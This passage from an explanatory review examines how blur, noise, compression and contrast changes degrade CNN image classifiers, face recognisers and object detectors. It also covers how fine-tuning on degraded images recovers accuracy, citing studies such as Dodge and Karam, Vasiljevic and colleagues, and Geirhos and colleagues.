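The same settings can be much harsher on small pictures. CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide, so a blur disk of radius 4 spans a quarter of their width. Both kinds of blur and the noise raised the error rate markedly on this dataset. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, motion blur and noise did little harm, and only defocus blur and the combination had a larger effect. The digits are plain strokes, and noise this weak leaves their edges intact.

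### Noise on birds, faces and a commercial service

ImageNet mixes easy distinctions with hard ones. Rodner, Simon and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Recognition in the Noisy Wild*, tested networks only on hard ones, mainly between 200 species of North American birds. They fine-tuned AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-19 on clean bird photographs, cropped each test picture to the bird, resized it and then added noise. On clean pictures, AlexNet scored 62.56%, GoogLeNet 77.75% and VGG-19 81.29%.

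Even a little noise lowered accuracy substantially. Setting 4% of the pixel values to zero lowered accuracy by about 20 points for AlexNet and GoogLeNet and about 10 for VGG-19. On a set of flower photographs, Gaussian noise on the brightness, with a standard deviation of 16, halved AlexNet's accuracy from 86.96% to 43.6%. That noise is only a little stronger than the mildest level in Dodge and Karam's test. Noise on the colour saturation reduced accuracy much less, as did shifting all colours together.

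Combining two kinds of noise also lowered accuracy more than either kind did alone. With brightness noise at σ = 4 and black values at 2%, accuracy on the birds was 48.5%, almost 12 points lower than with the brightness noise alone and over 3 points lower than with the black values alone. Most of the studies applied one degradation at a time, so their results probably understate the loss on a photograph that is dark, grainy and blurred at once.

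Rodner and colleagues also worked out how to predict which pictures noise would affect most. For a small amount of noise n, the change in the network's output f is roughly linear:

f(x + n) − f(x) ≈ ∇f(x) · n

The gradient ∇f(x) measures how strongly the output responds to each pixel value. If the noise is independent for each value and has variance σ², the variance of the output is

Var ≈ σ² ‖∇f(x)‖²

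One backward pass through the network gives the gradient, so the method doesn't require running many noisy copies of the picture. The predictions correlated strongly with the measured variation at low noise but less strongly at higher noise, where the linear approximation fails.

The most sensitive pictures tended to show low-contrast birds, while the least sensitive tended to show birds with distinctive colour patterns. The network was often highly confident about clean versions of the sensitive pictures, yet noise with σ = 1 changed its scores considerably, so high confidence on a clean image doesn't guarantee the same answer on a slightly noisier one.

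Results for face recognition were similar. In *How Image Degradations Affect Deep CNN-based Face Recognition?*, Karahan, Kılınç Yıldırım and colleagues (2016) tested networks on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard set of face photographs. The networks had to match 3,143 photographs against reference pictures of 4,249 people, one picture per person. The researchers degraded only the photographs to be identified, as when a surveillance image is compared with a passport photograph. GoogLeNet ranked the right person first for 77.12% of the clean photographs, VGG-Face (a VGG network trained on faces) for 70.13% and AlexNet for 51.76%.

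Gaussian blur with σ from 1 to 5 reduced these figures steeply. At the highest noise levels (σ = 50 for Gaussian noise), all three networks identified fewer than 6% of the faces. Covering the eyes and eyebrows with a black rectangle lowered accuracy about as much, leaving GoogLeNet at 6.80%. Changing the colour balance had little effect. *Strengths and Weaknesses of Deep Learning Models for Face Recognition* (2017), a later study that tested four networks on the same photographs, also found that colour information had no significant influence.

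The networks above all came from research laboratories, but Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017), in *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*, tested a commercial online service that returns a list of labels for any picture. They started with 5% salt-and-pepper noise and added five percentage points at a time until the service returned completely different labels. Over 100 ImageNet pictures, this took 14.25% noise on average, and 35% was enough for every picture. On 40 portraits, the service stopped detecting a face at 23.8% noise on average. Gaussian noise gave similar results, though the paper gives no figures for it.

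These percentages measure changed answers, not lost accuracy. When Rodner and colleagues mirrored the bird photographs from left to right, AlexNet changed its answer for 14.05% of them, but its accuracy stayed at 62.56% because it gained as many correct answers as it lost. Hosseini and colleagues set a stricter test by requiring entirely different labels, but it still involves some judgement. One noisy picture of a gazelle was labelled "Ecosystem", "Leaf", "Forest" and "Flower", which miss the animal but could still describe an outdoor scene. The label "Biology" for the teapot is more clearly wrong.

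The service has also changed since their test on 7 April 2017. *Countering Inconsistent Labelling by Google's Vision API for Rotated Images* (2019) describes it as more robust to altered images than a few years earlier, although rotating an image could still change its labels.

### How well the compression result holds up

Dodge and Karam concluded that deep networks were reasonably reliable on compressed images, as long as the compression was not too strong. Roy and colleagues partly confirmed this in 2018 with six architectures and two small datasets, one of digits on photographic backgrounds and one of photographs in eight categories. JPEG compression made no difference to any network down to quality 20. Below that, ResNet-50 and MobileNet (a compact design for phones) lost accuracy sharply, while VGG, Inception v3 and a capsule network still did well close to quality 0. This last result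 probably doesn't carry over to ImageNet's thousand categories, because telling a flower from an airplane is easy enough that a coarse grid of coloured squares may sometimes suffice.

*Analyzing and Mitigating JPEG Compression Defects in Deep Learning*, a larger study by Ehrlich, Davis and colleagues first posted in November 2020, is less reassuring. It tested nine ImageNet classifiers at JPEG qualities from 10 to 90 and found that accuracy fell steeply under heavy to moderate compression. At quality 10, the worst-affected classifiers lost more than ten points of top-1 accuracy. Even when a separate network first repaired the compression damage, MobileNetV2, a successor to MobileNet, dropped from 68.63% at quality 20 to 64.64% at quality 10.

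This is hard to reconcile with a threshold "below quality 10". Dodge and Karam's curves start at quality 20, so any small loss already present at that quality does not appear as a fall. The networks also differ. For a simple classification task, the evidence supports quality 20 as a safer threshold than quality 10, but even at 20 an operator would have to check the specific network.

Ehrlich and colleagues observed that networks generally lost more accuracy on more complex tasks, such as object detection and segmentation. Most of the additional detection errors were missed objects. A classifier always outputs a category, so a low score for the right one may still be the highest. A detector reports an object only if its confidence is high enough, so a drop in confidence can remove the object from the output.

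The most extreme case was a network that detects computer-generated images by examining small patches. Its accuracy fell from almost 100% on clean images to around 50%, the same as guessing, even at JPEG quality 90, where most people would not notice any compression. Such a network may depend on faint statistical traces that JPEG discards first, whereas objects such as dogs remain recognizable without them.

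Surveillance cameras usually send compressed video, not JPEG files. In *Understanding How Video Quality Affects Object Detection Algorithms* (2019), Aqqa, Mantini and Shah recorded thirty uncompressed surveillance videos and compressed them with H.264, a common video standard. They tested four object detectors and measured mean average precision, which combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are right. H.264's quality setting, the constant rate factor, runs from 0 to 51, and higher values mean stronger compression. The table gives the percentage decrease in mean average precision from the uncompressed video.

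| Detector | Mildest setting (factor 29, 2 Mb/s) | Strongest setting (factor 47, 1 Mb/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 31.5% | 78.4% |
| SSD512 | 16.8% | 70.2% |
| YOLOv3 | 17.9% | 55.6% |
| RetinaNet | 21.8% | 78.1% |

These losses look much larger than those in the JPEG results, but part of the difference comes from the scoring. Aqqa and colleagues had no hand-drawn boxes, so they treated each detector's output on the uncompressed video as the correct answer. Any change from that output counted as a mistake, even if it corrected an earlier error. A detector with many uncertain detections would score badly on this measure. Still, for YOLOv3, which they examined in detail, most of the errors were missed objects, consistent with the JPEG study.

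Fewer tests support the claim about contrast. Apart from uniform grey, the lowest-contrast images Dodge and Karam tested kept 10% of their original contrast, so the result does not cover images at 1% to 5% contrast.

Karahan and colleagues changed contrast by multiplying every pixel value by a constant between 0.2 and 2, which also changes brightness. Halving or doubling the values reduced face recognition accuracy only moderately. Brightening did more harm than darkening, and the networks could recognize dark faces that people found difficult. A likely reason is that doubling pushes every value above 127 to the maximum of 255, erasing any detail in those areas. Multiplying by 0.2 still leaves about 50 distinct levels, which a network can process as easily as any other values.

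### Which architectures held up best

VGG networks did well in several of these studies. VGG-16 did best in Dodge and Karam's test, and VGG-19 was the most robust of the three networks on Rodner and colleagues' bird images. Roy and colleagues found the VGG networks more robust to Gaussian noise than the other conventional designs, and more robust to blur than ResNet-50 and Inception v3 on their digit images. On faces, VGG-Face lost accuracy more slowly than GoogLeNet as Gaussian noise increased, but GoogLeNet was about ten points more accurate in most of the tests.

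Comparisons with ResNet are also inconsistent. Vasiljevic and colleagues tested on all of ImageNet's categories and found ResNet more accurate than VGG-16 at every level of defocus blur. Roy and colleagues got the contrary result on ten classes of synthetic digits. The ImageNet result is more relevant for classifying ordinary photographs.

In Roy and colleagues' most striking result, a capsule network withstood heavy noise. A capsule is a group of neurons whose combined activity represents the properties of an object, such as its position. A capsule network replaces max pooling with a routing procedure that decides which capsules in the next layer receive each capsule's output. The one they tested was slightly less accurate than the other networks on clean images, but it was already more accurate than all of them when salt-and-pepper noise replaced 20% of the pixels, and it remained robust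 up to 80%. Gaussian noise hardly affected it.

They then built a deeper version by placing capsules on top of most of VGG-19. It reached 99.83% accuracy on clean photographs, about 6 percentage points more than the basic capsule network, but it was more sensitive to degradation than either that network or VGG-19. They concluded that the basic network was robust partly because it had few layers. Dodge and Karam had suggested the opposite about depth and noise.

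The results may have a simpler explanation. The basic capsule network takes images of 104 by 104 pixels, while the others take 224 by 224 or more. Because Roy and colleagues resized the pictures after degrading them, a picture shrunk to 104 pixels loses more of its noise and blur than one shrunk to 224. If the resizing averages neighbouring pixels, independent noise ends up about half as strong at the smaller size. The basic capsule network was also trained from scratch, whereas the conventional networks started from weights learned on ImageNet. Isolating the effect of capsules or depth would require giving all the networks the same input size and training.

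How networks rank under ordinary degradation is also a poor predictor of how they rank under deliberate attacks. Roy and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel value by a small fixed amount in whichever direction increases the network's error. The capsule network and the VGG networks did poorly under this attack, while ResNet-50 and Inception v3 were quite robust. This order was nearly the reverse of the one under noise.

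None of these rankings is a good basis for choosing a network in 2026. The newest classifier tested is EfficientNet B3, a 2019 design in Ehrlich and colleagues' JPEG study, and none of the tests includes a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text as input. The order of the degradations is somewhat more likely to last, because blur and noise caused large losses in every family of network these groups tried. The supposed resistance to compression had already weakened by 2020.

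## What degradation does inside the network

Accuracy figures show how often a network fails on degraded images, but not where in the network the failure begins. In 2016, Dodge and Karam ran clean, blurred and noisy versions of their Persian cat image through VGG-16 and compared the outputs of its first and last convolutional layers.

### The Persian cat in the first and last layers

Each filter in a convolutional layer produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that shows how strongly the filter responded at each position in the picture. Blur changed the first layer's feature maps only slightly, but the last layer's maps differed considerably from the clean picture's. Noise disturbed the first layer's maps because many of that layer's filters responded to the noise itself. The last layer's maps were less noisy but still differed greatly from the clean ones.

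Simple arithmetic accounts for much of what happens in the first layer. Before it applies its nonlinear function, the layer convolves the image x with a filter w and adds a bias. The order of two convolutions makes no difference, so for a blur kernel k and noise n,

w ∗ (k ∗ x) = k ∗ (w ∗ x)

w ∗ (x + n) = w ∗ x + w ∗ n

Blurring the image therefore only blurs the feature map, and outlines stay in place. Noise adds a random pattern, w ∗ n, regardless of what the image contains, so even a plain background, where the clean map is almost empty, fills with responses.

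Dodge and Karam concluded that small changes in the first layer grow into larger ones at higher layers. That is plausible, but they judged by eye from a single picture. The first-layer change may also be larger than it looks. If a filter subtracts two values two pixels apart, a Gaussian blur with σ = 2 cuts its peak response at a sharp edge to about 40% of its original value. The feature map still shows the same outline, but the next layer receives a much weaker signal.

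### Texture or fine detail?

Dodge and Karam suggested, but did not test, that blur reduces accuracy because it removes particular textures that the network may depend on to classify an image. If so, VGG-16 identifies a Persian cat largely by its fur, and blur removes that texture even though it leaves the cat's outline intact.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) tested how much networks rely on texture by making pictures whose shape and texture belong to different categories. They used style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one picture in the style of another, to produce images such as a cat with elephant skin. The table counts only answers that matched either the shape or the texture, which leaves out the many that matched neither.

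| | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

Small patches of an image are enough for fairly high scores on ImageNet. The same paper reports that BagNet-9, a modified ResNet-50 whose units cover at most 9 by 9 pixels, reached 70.0% top-5 accuracy, compared with 92.9% for the ordinary ResNet-50. A patch that small can show fur but not the shape of a cat. The strongest defocus blur that Vasiljevic and colleagues used is almost 11 pixels wide at the network's usual input scale, so it would smear the whole patch.

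Networks clearly rely on texture, but whether this makes them fragile is less clear. VGG-16 classified images by texture most often and AlexNet least often, yet VGG-16 lost accuracy more slowly under noise than Dodge and Karam's copy of AlexNet. The two networks differ in many other ways, so a fairer test keeps the architecture fixed and changes only the training images.

Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer revealed the category. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose the shape in 81% of cases where shape and texture suggested different categories. It also did better than the ordinary ResNet-50 on almost every degradation they tried, including uniform noise and low contrast.

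The exception was blur, to which the shape-trained network was more sensitive. This fits poorly with the 2016 conjecture about blur, under which a network that ignores texture should lose little when blur removes it. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the paintings contained too much fine detail and that the network came to rely on sharp edges, which blur also destroys. Training on ordinary and repainted images together improved accuracy on defocus and motion blur, but the combined set is also more varied, which may help even if the network learns no more about shape.

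Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, instead asked which spatial frequencies a network is sensitive to. They added one wave pattern U at a time to the test images:

x′ = x + r · v · U

Here r is randomly +1 or −1, v sets the strength, and the squared values of U sum to one. Repeating the test for many frequencies shows which waves cause the most errors. An ordinary ResNet-50 was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. On ImageNet, v was 15.7 for pixel values between 0 and 1, a typical change of about 18 grey levels out of 255 in an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Some waves of that strength cut accuracy from 76% to below 30%.

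They also trained a ResNet-50 with a filter in front of it that removes high frequencies from every image. The table compares its top-1 accuracy with that of the ordinary network, averaged over the five severities of each degradation in ImageNet-C.

| Images | Ordinary ResNet-50 | With high frequencies removed |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.2% | 70.8% |
| Defocus blur | 50.2% | 58.0% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 41.9% | 60.0% |
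| Gaussian noise | 44.9% | 49.0% |
| Low contrast | 44.5% | 34.7% |
| Fog | 57.2% | 40.3% |

The filter halved the loss from defocus blur, from 26 points to 13. A network that has never received fine detail loses less accuracy when blur removes it. This fits Dodge and Karam's conjecture fairly well if "texture" includes all fine detail, including sharp edges. The remaining 13-point loss shows that blur also damages information below the filter's cutoff.

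Frequency does not explain everything, though. Yin and colleagues trained a network on small CIFAR-10 images with random noise that had the same average frequency content as fog. Accuracy on the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%, although the training should have helped if frequency content were all that mattered. Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies fairly easily, but not low ones, because photographs carry most of their content in low frequencies.

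The pattern of sensitivity also depends on the dataset, the training method and the architecture. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) found this in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* by calculating the sensitivity from the gradient of the network's output with respect to the image. The results for ResNet-50 may therefore not hold for VGG-16. Later work on shape and texture includes *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (2026), which is about strengthening a network's preference for shape by modifying its max pooling.

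### Early layers or late layers?

Zhou and colleagues expected degradation to disturb mainly edges and textures, so they thought retraining the early layers would be enough to repair a network. In both of their small networks, tuning the first three trainable layers gave nearly the same error rate as tuning all the trainable layers. They concluded that degradation mostly affects low-level rather than high-level information.

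Their networks were too shallow to support that conclusion. Their CIFAR-10 network has five trainable layers, of which only the first three are convolutional. LeNet-5, which they used for handwritten digits, has four trainable layers. The experiments show that the last layer or two can stay unchanged, but they do not distinguish early convolutional layers from late ones. Zhou and colleagues also tuned the first three of AlexNet's five convolutional layers, which could have been more informative, but they did not tune the whole network for comparison.

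They also measured how much edge and texture information the feature maps contained. For a feature map F, they calculated how steeply the values change at each position (m,n):

g(m,n) = √[(F ∗ s_x)²(m,n) + (F ∗ s_y)²(m,n)]

The Sobel filters s_x and s_y measure horizontal and vertical change. The study then took the variance of g over all positions and averaged it over the feature maps. A map with sharp edges has a few steep places and many flat ones, so its variance is high. For example, if g is 1 at one of ten positions and 0 at the others, its variance is 0.09. If blur spreads the same change over five positions, with g = 0.2 at each, the variance drops to 0.01.

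In the last convolutional layer of the CIFAR-10 network, blur lowered this variance. Fine-tuning on blurred images brought it close to its value for clean images in the original network, and training from scratch gave a still higher value. Zhou and colleagues inferred that fine-tuning makes the feature maps of degraded images resemble those of clean ones.

The variance is weak evidence for that resemblance. Two maps can have the same variance but respond in entirely different places. Doubling every response quadruples the variance, so fine-tuning could restore the variance just by amplifying weakened responses.

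Vasiljevic and colleagues compared feature maps position by position, at each of VGG-16's five pooling layers. At every position they wrote down a 1 for each channel (one filter's output) with a positive response and a 0 for each channel without one. They did this for a sharp image and for the same image with defocus blur of radius 8, then counted the channels that differed. This count is the Hamming distance, and dividing it by the number of channels C gives

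d = (1/C) Σ_c |b_c − b′_c|

where b_c and b′_c are the binary values for the sharp and blurred images. If 128 of 512 channels switch on or off, d is 0.25.

In the original VGG-16, sharp and blurred images produced different patterns at all five pooling layers. After fine-tuning on a mixture of sharp and blurred images, the distance between these patterns was low at the fifth layer and, to a lesser extent, at the fourth, but remained high in the early layers. Vasiljevic and colleagues suggest that units in the early layers may cover too small an area of the image to take blur into account, or that it is easier for a network to become insensitive to blur at the level of meaning.

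The small-area explanation is plausible for VGG-16's first pooling layer, where each unit covers a width of 6 pixels, less than the blur disk's width of 11 pixels. It is less plausible for the third pooling layer, where each unit covers 44 pixels.

This evidence, too, comes from a single example image. It also shows only whether each response is positive, so a barely positive response counts as much as a strong one. That may explain why Vasiljevic and colleagues found large differences in the original network's early layers, whereas Dodge and Karam saw little change in the first layer. Many weak responses can switch on or off without visibly altering a feature map.

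The findings of Zhou and of Vasiljevic can both be true, since Zhou and colleagues studied which weights need to change, while Vasiljevic and colleagues studied where in the network the responses to sharp and blurred images become alike. A change to early weights affects every later layer. The early responses to a sharp and a blurred image can still differ, as long as later layers turn both into nearly the same pattern. Vasiljevic and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network, so the distances they report between responses cannot show which weights made the responses alike.

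Dodge and Karam provided better evidence in 2017. They combined three copies of VGG-16, one each for clean, noisy and blurred images, and split the network at different depths. In some versions they adapted only the layers before the split, and in others only the layers after it, while the remaining layers kept the weights learned from clean images. The scores below are accuracies on Caltech101, a collection of photographs of common objects, averaged over all severities of blur and noise.

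| Convolutional layers before the split | Only earlier layers adapted | Only later layers adapted |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| 13 (all) | 0.77 | 0.64 |

Adapting every layer gave 0.76, and a single network trained only on clean images scored 0.46. Dodge and Karam concluded that the early layers are more important to adapt and that the later ones can stay the same. This is right if "early" means all the convolutional layers, because adapting only the fully connected layers gave just 0.64. But the first two layers could stay unchanged without lowering the score, so the conclusion is wrong for them.

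With the split after seven layers, adapting either part worked about equally well. The scores were also close on two other datasets. Adapting either part gave 0.47 on Caltech256, while on Scene67, a set of indoor scenes, adapting the earlier layers gave 0.45 and adapting the later ones gave 0.44. The repair does not seem to depend on one fixed location, since either group of convolutional layers can make up for much of the damage while the other stays frozen.

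Fine-tuning on degraded images can change what neurons in late layers respond to. Dodge and Karam took single neurons in the eleventh convolutional layer and searched for the image that would activate each one most, starting from random pixels and adjusting them step by step. After fine-tuning on blur or noise, some neurons responded to the same patterns as before and others to altered ones. For a few, the search found no image that raised the response at all. Dodge and Karam suggest that fine-tuning had switched these neurons off, but a search from a random start can also fail for a neuron that still works.

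Tuning the early layers may still be better when training images are scarce. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) found in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* that tuning only the first few layers worked best for image corruptions, while tuning other layers worked best for other kinds of change in the data. They argue that tuning more weights on a small dataset can erase useful information from the original training. This supports Zhou and colleagues' method, but not their claim that degradation has little effect on high-level information.

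### Uncertain predictions, repeated answers

The studies use entropy to measure two things, one of which is the uncertainty of a single prediction. In VGG-16, this entropy rose with blur, but Vasiljevic and colleagues reduced it from 3.80 to 1.66 at radius 8 by fine-tuning the network on sharp and blurred images.

Geirhos and colleagues also measured how evenly a network's final answers to many images were spread across the categories. They used the same formula, but replaced each category's probability with its share of the answers and took logarithms to base 2, which gives a result in bits.

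With 16 equally frequent categories, a network that uses all of them equally often has the maximum response entropy, 4 bits. A network that divides its answers evenly between "dog" and "bird" has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that always answers "bottle" has an entropy of zero.

Degradation lowered the entropy of the networks' answers, meaning they were spread less evenly across the categories. ResNet-152 answered "bottle" for almost every image with strong uniform noise, and mostly "dog" or "bird" for images with phase noise. Category frequencies in the training data did not fully explain these biases. People still chose all the categories about equally often.

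A network can be very uncertain about each image and still give the same answer every time. Suppose it always assigns 10% to "bottle" and 6% to each of the other 15 categories. The entropy of each prediction is then 3.99 bits, close to the maximum of 4, but the entropy of the answers is zero because the answer is always "bottle". Something like this could happen under heavy noise, when the images differ so little from one another that the same category always gets a slightly higher probability than the rest.

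Geirhos and colleagues found that uncertainty generally rose with severity, but under uniform noise and eidolon scrambling, it fell again in all three of their networks at some of the higher severities. ResNet-152's uncertainty also fell under strong blur. At those severities, a network can give the same few answers with high confidence. This weakens the suggestion by Vasiljevic and colleagues that a camera system could use low confidence to reject a bad photograph. This check may work for the moderate blur they tested, but it could miss some of the worst images.

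Geirhos and colleagues tested whether the repeated answers come only from always picking the most probable category. They drew ResNet-50's answers at random according to the network's probabilities. They also made those probabilities more even by raising the temperature, a number that divides the network's scores before the softmax.

Under uniform noise with w = 0.1, the network's accuracy fell below 10%, close to guessing, when the temperature was high enough to make its answers as varied as people's. People scored about 75% on the same task.

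Training on degraded images prevented the collapse onto a few categories. The entropy of these networks' answers stayed close to 4 bits even at severities where their accuracy was low. So a lack of information in the image can't by itself explain why an ordinary network keeps answering "bottle".

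## Training on the degradation used in the test

Vasiljevic and colleagues added blurred photographs to VGG-16's training set, without changing the architecture, to find out how much of the accuracy lost to blur came from a lack of blurred training examples. This is matched training, which means training on the same kind of degradation used in the test.

### Three epochs on sharp and blurred photographs

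Vasiljevic and colleagues started from the published weights of VGG-16 and trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million training photographs. They prepared each photograph as follows:

1. They resized it so that its shorter side was 356, 384 or 410 pixels, picking the size at random so that objects varied a little in scale.
2. They left it sharp or blurred it with a disk of radius 2, 4, 6 or 8, using the five options equally often.
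3. They shrank it by a factor of 256/384, so that a given blur always had the same width at the network's input.
4. They cut out a random square of 224 by 224 pixels.

The network processed these images in batches of 128, for two epochs at a learning rate of 0.001 and a third at 0.0001. Top-5 accuracy on images with a blur radius of 8 rose from 60.97% to 87.01%. To compare this with other experiments, it helps to work out how much of the original loss the training recovered:

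share recovered = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (clean accuracy − accuracy before)

= (87.01 − 60.97) / (90.88 − 60.97) = 26.04 / 29.91 = 87%

Accuracy on sharp photographs barely changed, from 90.88% to 90.59%. The table shows how the result depended on the training mix.

| Training images | Sharp test images | Radius 8 test images | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network, no fine-tuning | 90.88% | 60.97% | – |
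| Sharp and radii 2, 4, 6, 8 | 90.59% | 87.01% | 87% |
| Sharp and radius 8 | 91.03% | 87.88% | 90% |
| Radius 8 only | 16.10% | 88.43% | 92% |

Camera shake gave a similar result. Training on both sharp and shaken images raised accuracy on shaken ones from 69.02% to 88.84%, recovering 91% of the accuracy lost to shake. The training used 10,000 random shake paths and the test used 100 different ones, so the network can't have just memorised particular paths.

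Two of the mixes with sharp images slightly improved accuracy on sharp photographs. The better one, which combined sharp images with blur of radius 4, reached 91.36%. Vasiljevic and colleagues suggest that moderate blur acts as data augmentation, where extra variety in the training images helps the network generalise. But VGG-16 had originally learned from images at several scales, and all of these runs trained and tested it at scale 256, so three more epochs at a single scale might have raised accuracy without any blur. Their results don't include a run on sharp images alone, which would have settled this.

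Fine-tuning also reduced accuracy on sharp images more at a larger scale. At scale 512, where the same blur is twice as wide at the network's input, fine-tuning raised accuracy at radius 8 from 22.52% to 81.54%. This recovered 86% of the accuracy lost to blur, almost the same share as before, but accuracy on sharp images fell by 2.9 points. The original VGG-16 does best on sharp images when it averages its predictions over both scales, which gives 92.17%. Two fine-tuned networks, one for each scale, together reached 91.10%. Compared with the best use of the original network, fine-tuning therefore lowered accuracy on sharp images by about one point, not 0.3.

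### Why clean images must stay in the mix

Training only on images blurred at radius 8 gave the highest accuracy at that radius, but only half a point more than training on sharp images and radius 8 together. It also cut accuracy on sharp photographs from 90.88% to 16.10%, because the network had adapted to images without fine detail. This happened even though training started from weights that had worked well on sharp images.

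Pei, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of Image Degradations to CNN-based Image Classification*, found a more gradual version of this effect. They fine-tuned VGG-16 on Caltech-256, about 30,000 photographs of common objects, using one severity of motion blur at a time. Top-1 accuracy on clean images fell from 81.0% to 70.8% after training on blur 15 pixels long, to 67.1% at 20 pixels and to 60.0% at 25 pixels. Training on clean images and all six blur lengths together kept clean accuracy at 76.2%. This loss of almost five points was far larger than the one Vasiljevic and colleagues saw with their mixture, but the blur was also much longer.

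In their 2017 experiments with blur and noise, Dodge and Karam left half of each training batch clean. They credited Vasiljevic and colleagues with showing that an even split of clean and degraded images works best, but Vasiljevic and colleagues did not compare proportions, and only a fifth of the images in their main defocus and camera-shake mixes were sharp.

In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) varied the share of degraded training images from 0% to 100%, training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 ten times at each setting. Without degraded examples, the network classified about 25% of images correctly when salt-and-pepper noise replaced a fifth of the pixels. Degrading 10% to 20% of the training images raised this to about 91%. For Gaussian blur with σ = 2, which is heavy for images 32 pixels wide, the same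 share raised accuracy from about 20% to above 80%.

Larger shares of degraded images added little benefit for any of the degradations. With salt-and-pepper noise they barely lowered clean accuracy, but with strong blur clean accuracy fell further as the share grew. For a small task like CIFAR-10, a mostly clean training set therefore gives most of the benefit with little loss of clean accuracy. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues did not test ImageNet, where a network must learn a thousand categories and might need more blurred examples.

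### Fine-tuning a few layers with less data

In Zhou and colleagues' tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, both fine-tuning and retraining from scratch greatly reduced the error rate. The two methods did about equally well at low severity, but retraining did better at high severity and, on CIFAR-10, when blur and noise occurred together.

Retraining likely did better than fine-tuning because fine-tuning used a much lower learning rate, which kept the weights close to values that suited clean images. Frozen layers can't explain the difference, because tuning every layer was hardly better than tuning the first three. Fine-tuning also saved only a modest amount of time on these networks. On CIFAR-10 it took 90 minutes, compared with 135 for retraining.

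For ImageNet, Zhou and colleagues trained on 50,000 photographs, about 4% of the full training set, degraded with the same mixture of blur and noise as the test images. They fine-tuned the first three layers of AlexNet for 20 epochs, which took 30 hours. Top-1 error on degraded test images fell from 53.1% to 47.7%. Error on clean images was 42.9% before fine-tuning, so the method recovered 5.4 of the 10.2 points lost to degradation, or 53%. For top-5 error, it recovered 57%. After fine-tuning, top-1 error on clean images was still 42.9%, and top-5 error rose only from 20.1% to 20.4%.

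Results on clean images held up even though Zhou and colleagues do not mention keeping any clean images in the training set. The degradation was mild, the later layers stayed frozen, and the learning rate was extremely low, from 10⁻⁸ down to 10⁻¹⁰. Each of these would have limited how far the network moved from its original behaviour, and perhaps how much accuracy it could recover.

The experiments behind the 87% and 53% differ in the network, the number of training images, the layers adapted and the degradation, so the figures don't show that VGG-16 can adapt to degradation and AlexNet cannot. In an intermediate case, *DeepCorrect* (2017), Borkar and Karam fine-tuned all of AlexNet's layers on a mixture of clean and degraded ImageNet photographs for about ten epochs. Their blur and noise were far stronger than Zhou's, yet they recovered a larger share of the lost accuracy. The table lists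 Zhou's error rates as accuracies (100% minus the error).

| Study and test degradation | Network and score | Clean, before training | Degraded, before training | Degraded, after training | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vasiljevic and colleagues, defocus radius 8 | VGG-16, top-5 | 90.88% | 60.97% | 87.01% | 87% |
| Zhou and colleagues, mild blur and noise | AlexNet, top-1 | 57.1% | 46.9% | 52.3% | 53% |
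| Borkar and Karam, Gaussian blur, σ 1–6 | AlexNet, top-1 | 56.94% | 23.05% | 45.96% | 68% |
| Borkar and Karam, Gaussian noise, σ 10–100 | AlexNet, top-1 | 56.94% | 23.75% | 48.94% | 76% |
| Pei and colleagues, motion blur, length 40 | VGG-16, top-1 | 81.0% | 11.2% | 59.0% | 68% |

AlexNet itself therefore did not limit Zhou and colleagues to 53%. Their small training set and frozen layers are more likely reasons, though the low learning rate may also have contributed.

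Freezing most of the network can still help when there are few degraded images. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Lee and colleagues, tuning only the first block had an average advantage of almost three points, which shrank as they added images. Bianchi, Vendra and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Image Classification Robustness through Selective CNN-Filters Fine-Tuning*, tuned only the quarter of the filters whose outputs changed most under blur or noise. This worked better than tuning every filter in the same layers when there were few degraded images, but worse when there were many or when the degradation was strong.

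A few thousand photographs can be enough for a large gain in accuracy if they are degraded anew each time they are used in training. Dodge and Karam fine-tuned every layer of VGG-16 on Caltech101 with 25 training images per category, drawing a new severity for every degraded image in every batch. Averaged over all severities, accuracy on noisy images rose from 0.58 to 0.79 after training on noise, and accuracy on blurred images rose from 0.35 to 0.71 after training on blur. On Caltech256, both gains were 20 points. However, both datasets have far fewer categories than ImageNet, and the network had already learned its basic features from ImageNet's clean photographs.

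### Segmentation recovers less

Fine-tuning was much less successful when the network had to label every pixel. Vasiljevic and colleagues trained their segmentation network on sharp and blurred images for eight epochs, then measured the mean intersection over union again for all pixels and for those within four pixels of an object's edge.

| Test images | All pixels, before | All pixels, after | Near edges, before | Near edges, after |
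|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 70.0% | 68.2% | 55.5% | 54.2% |
| Radius 2 | 63.8% | 64.8% | 47.0% | 50.2% |
| Radius 4 | 50.0% | 58.7% | 33.5% | 44.2% |
| Radius 6 | 35.2% | 51.3% | 21.8% | 37.3% |
| Radius 8 | 23.1% | 43.0% | 13.2% | 30.5% |

At radius 8, training on blurred images recovered 19.9 of the 46.9 points lost to blur. That is 42%, about half the share recovered in classification. At radius 2, the training raised the score by only one point, and it lowered the score on sharp images by 1.8 points. It could therefore lower the overall score for a camera that is usually in focus.

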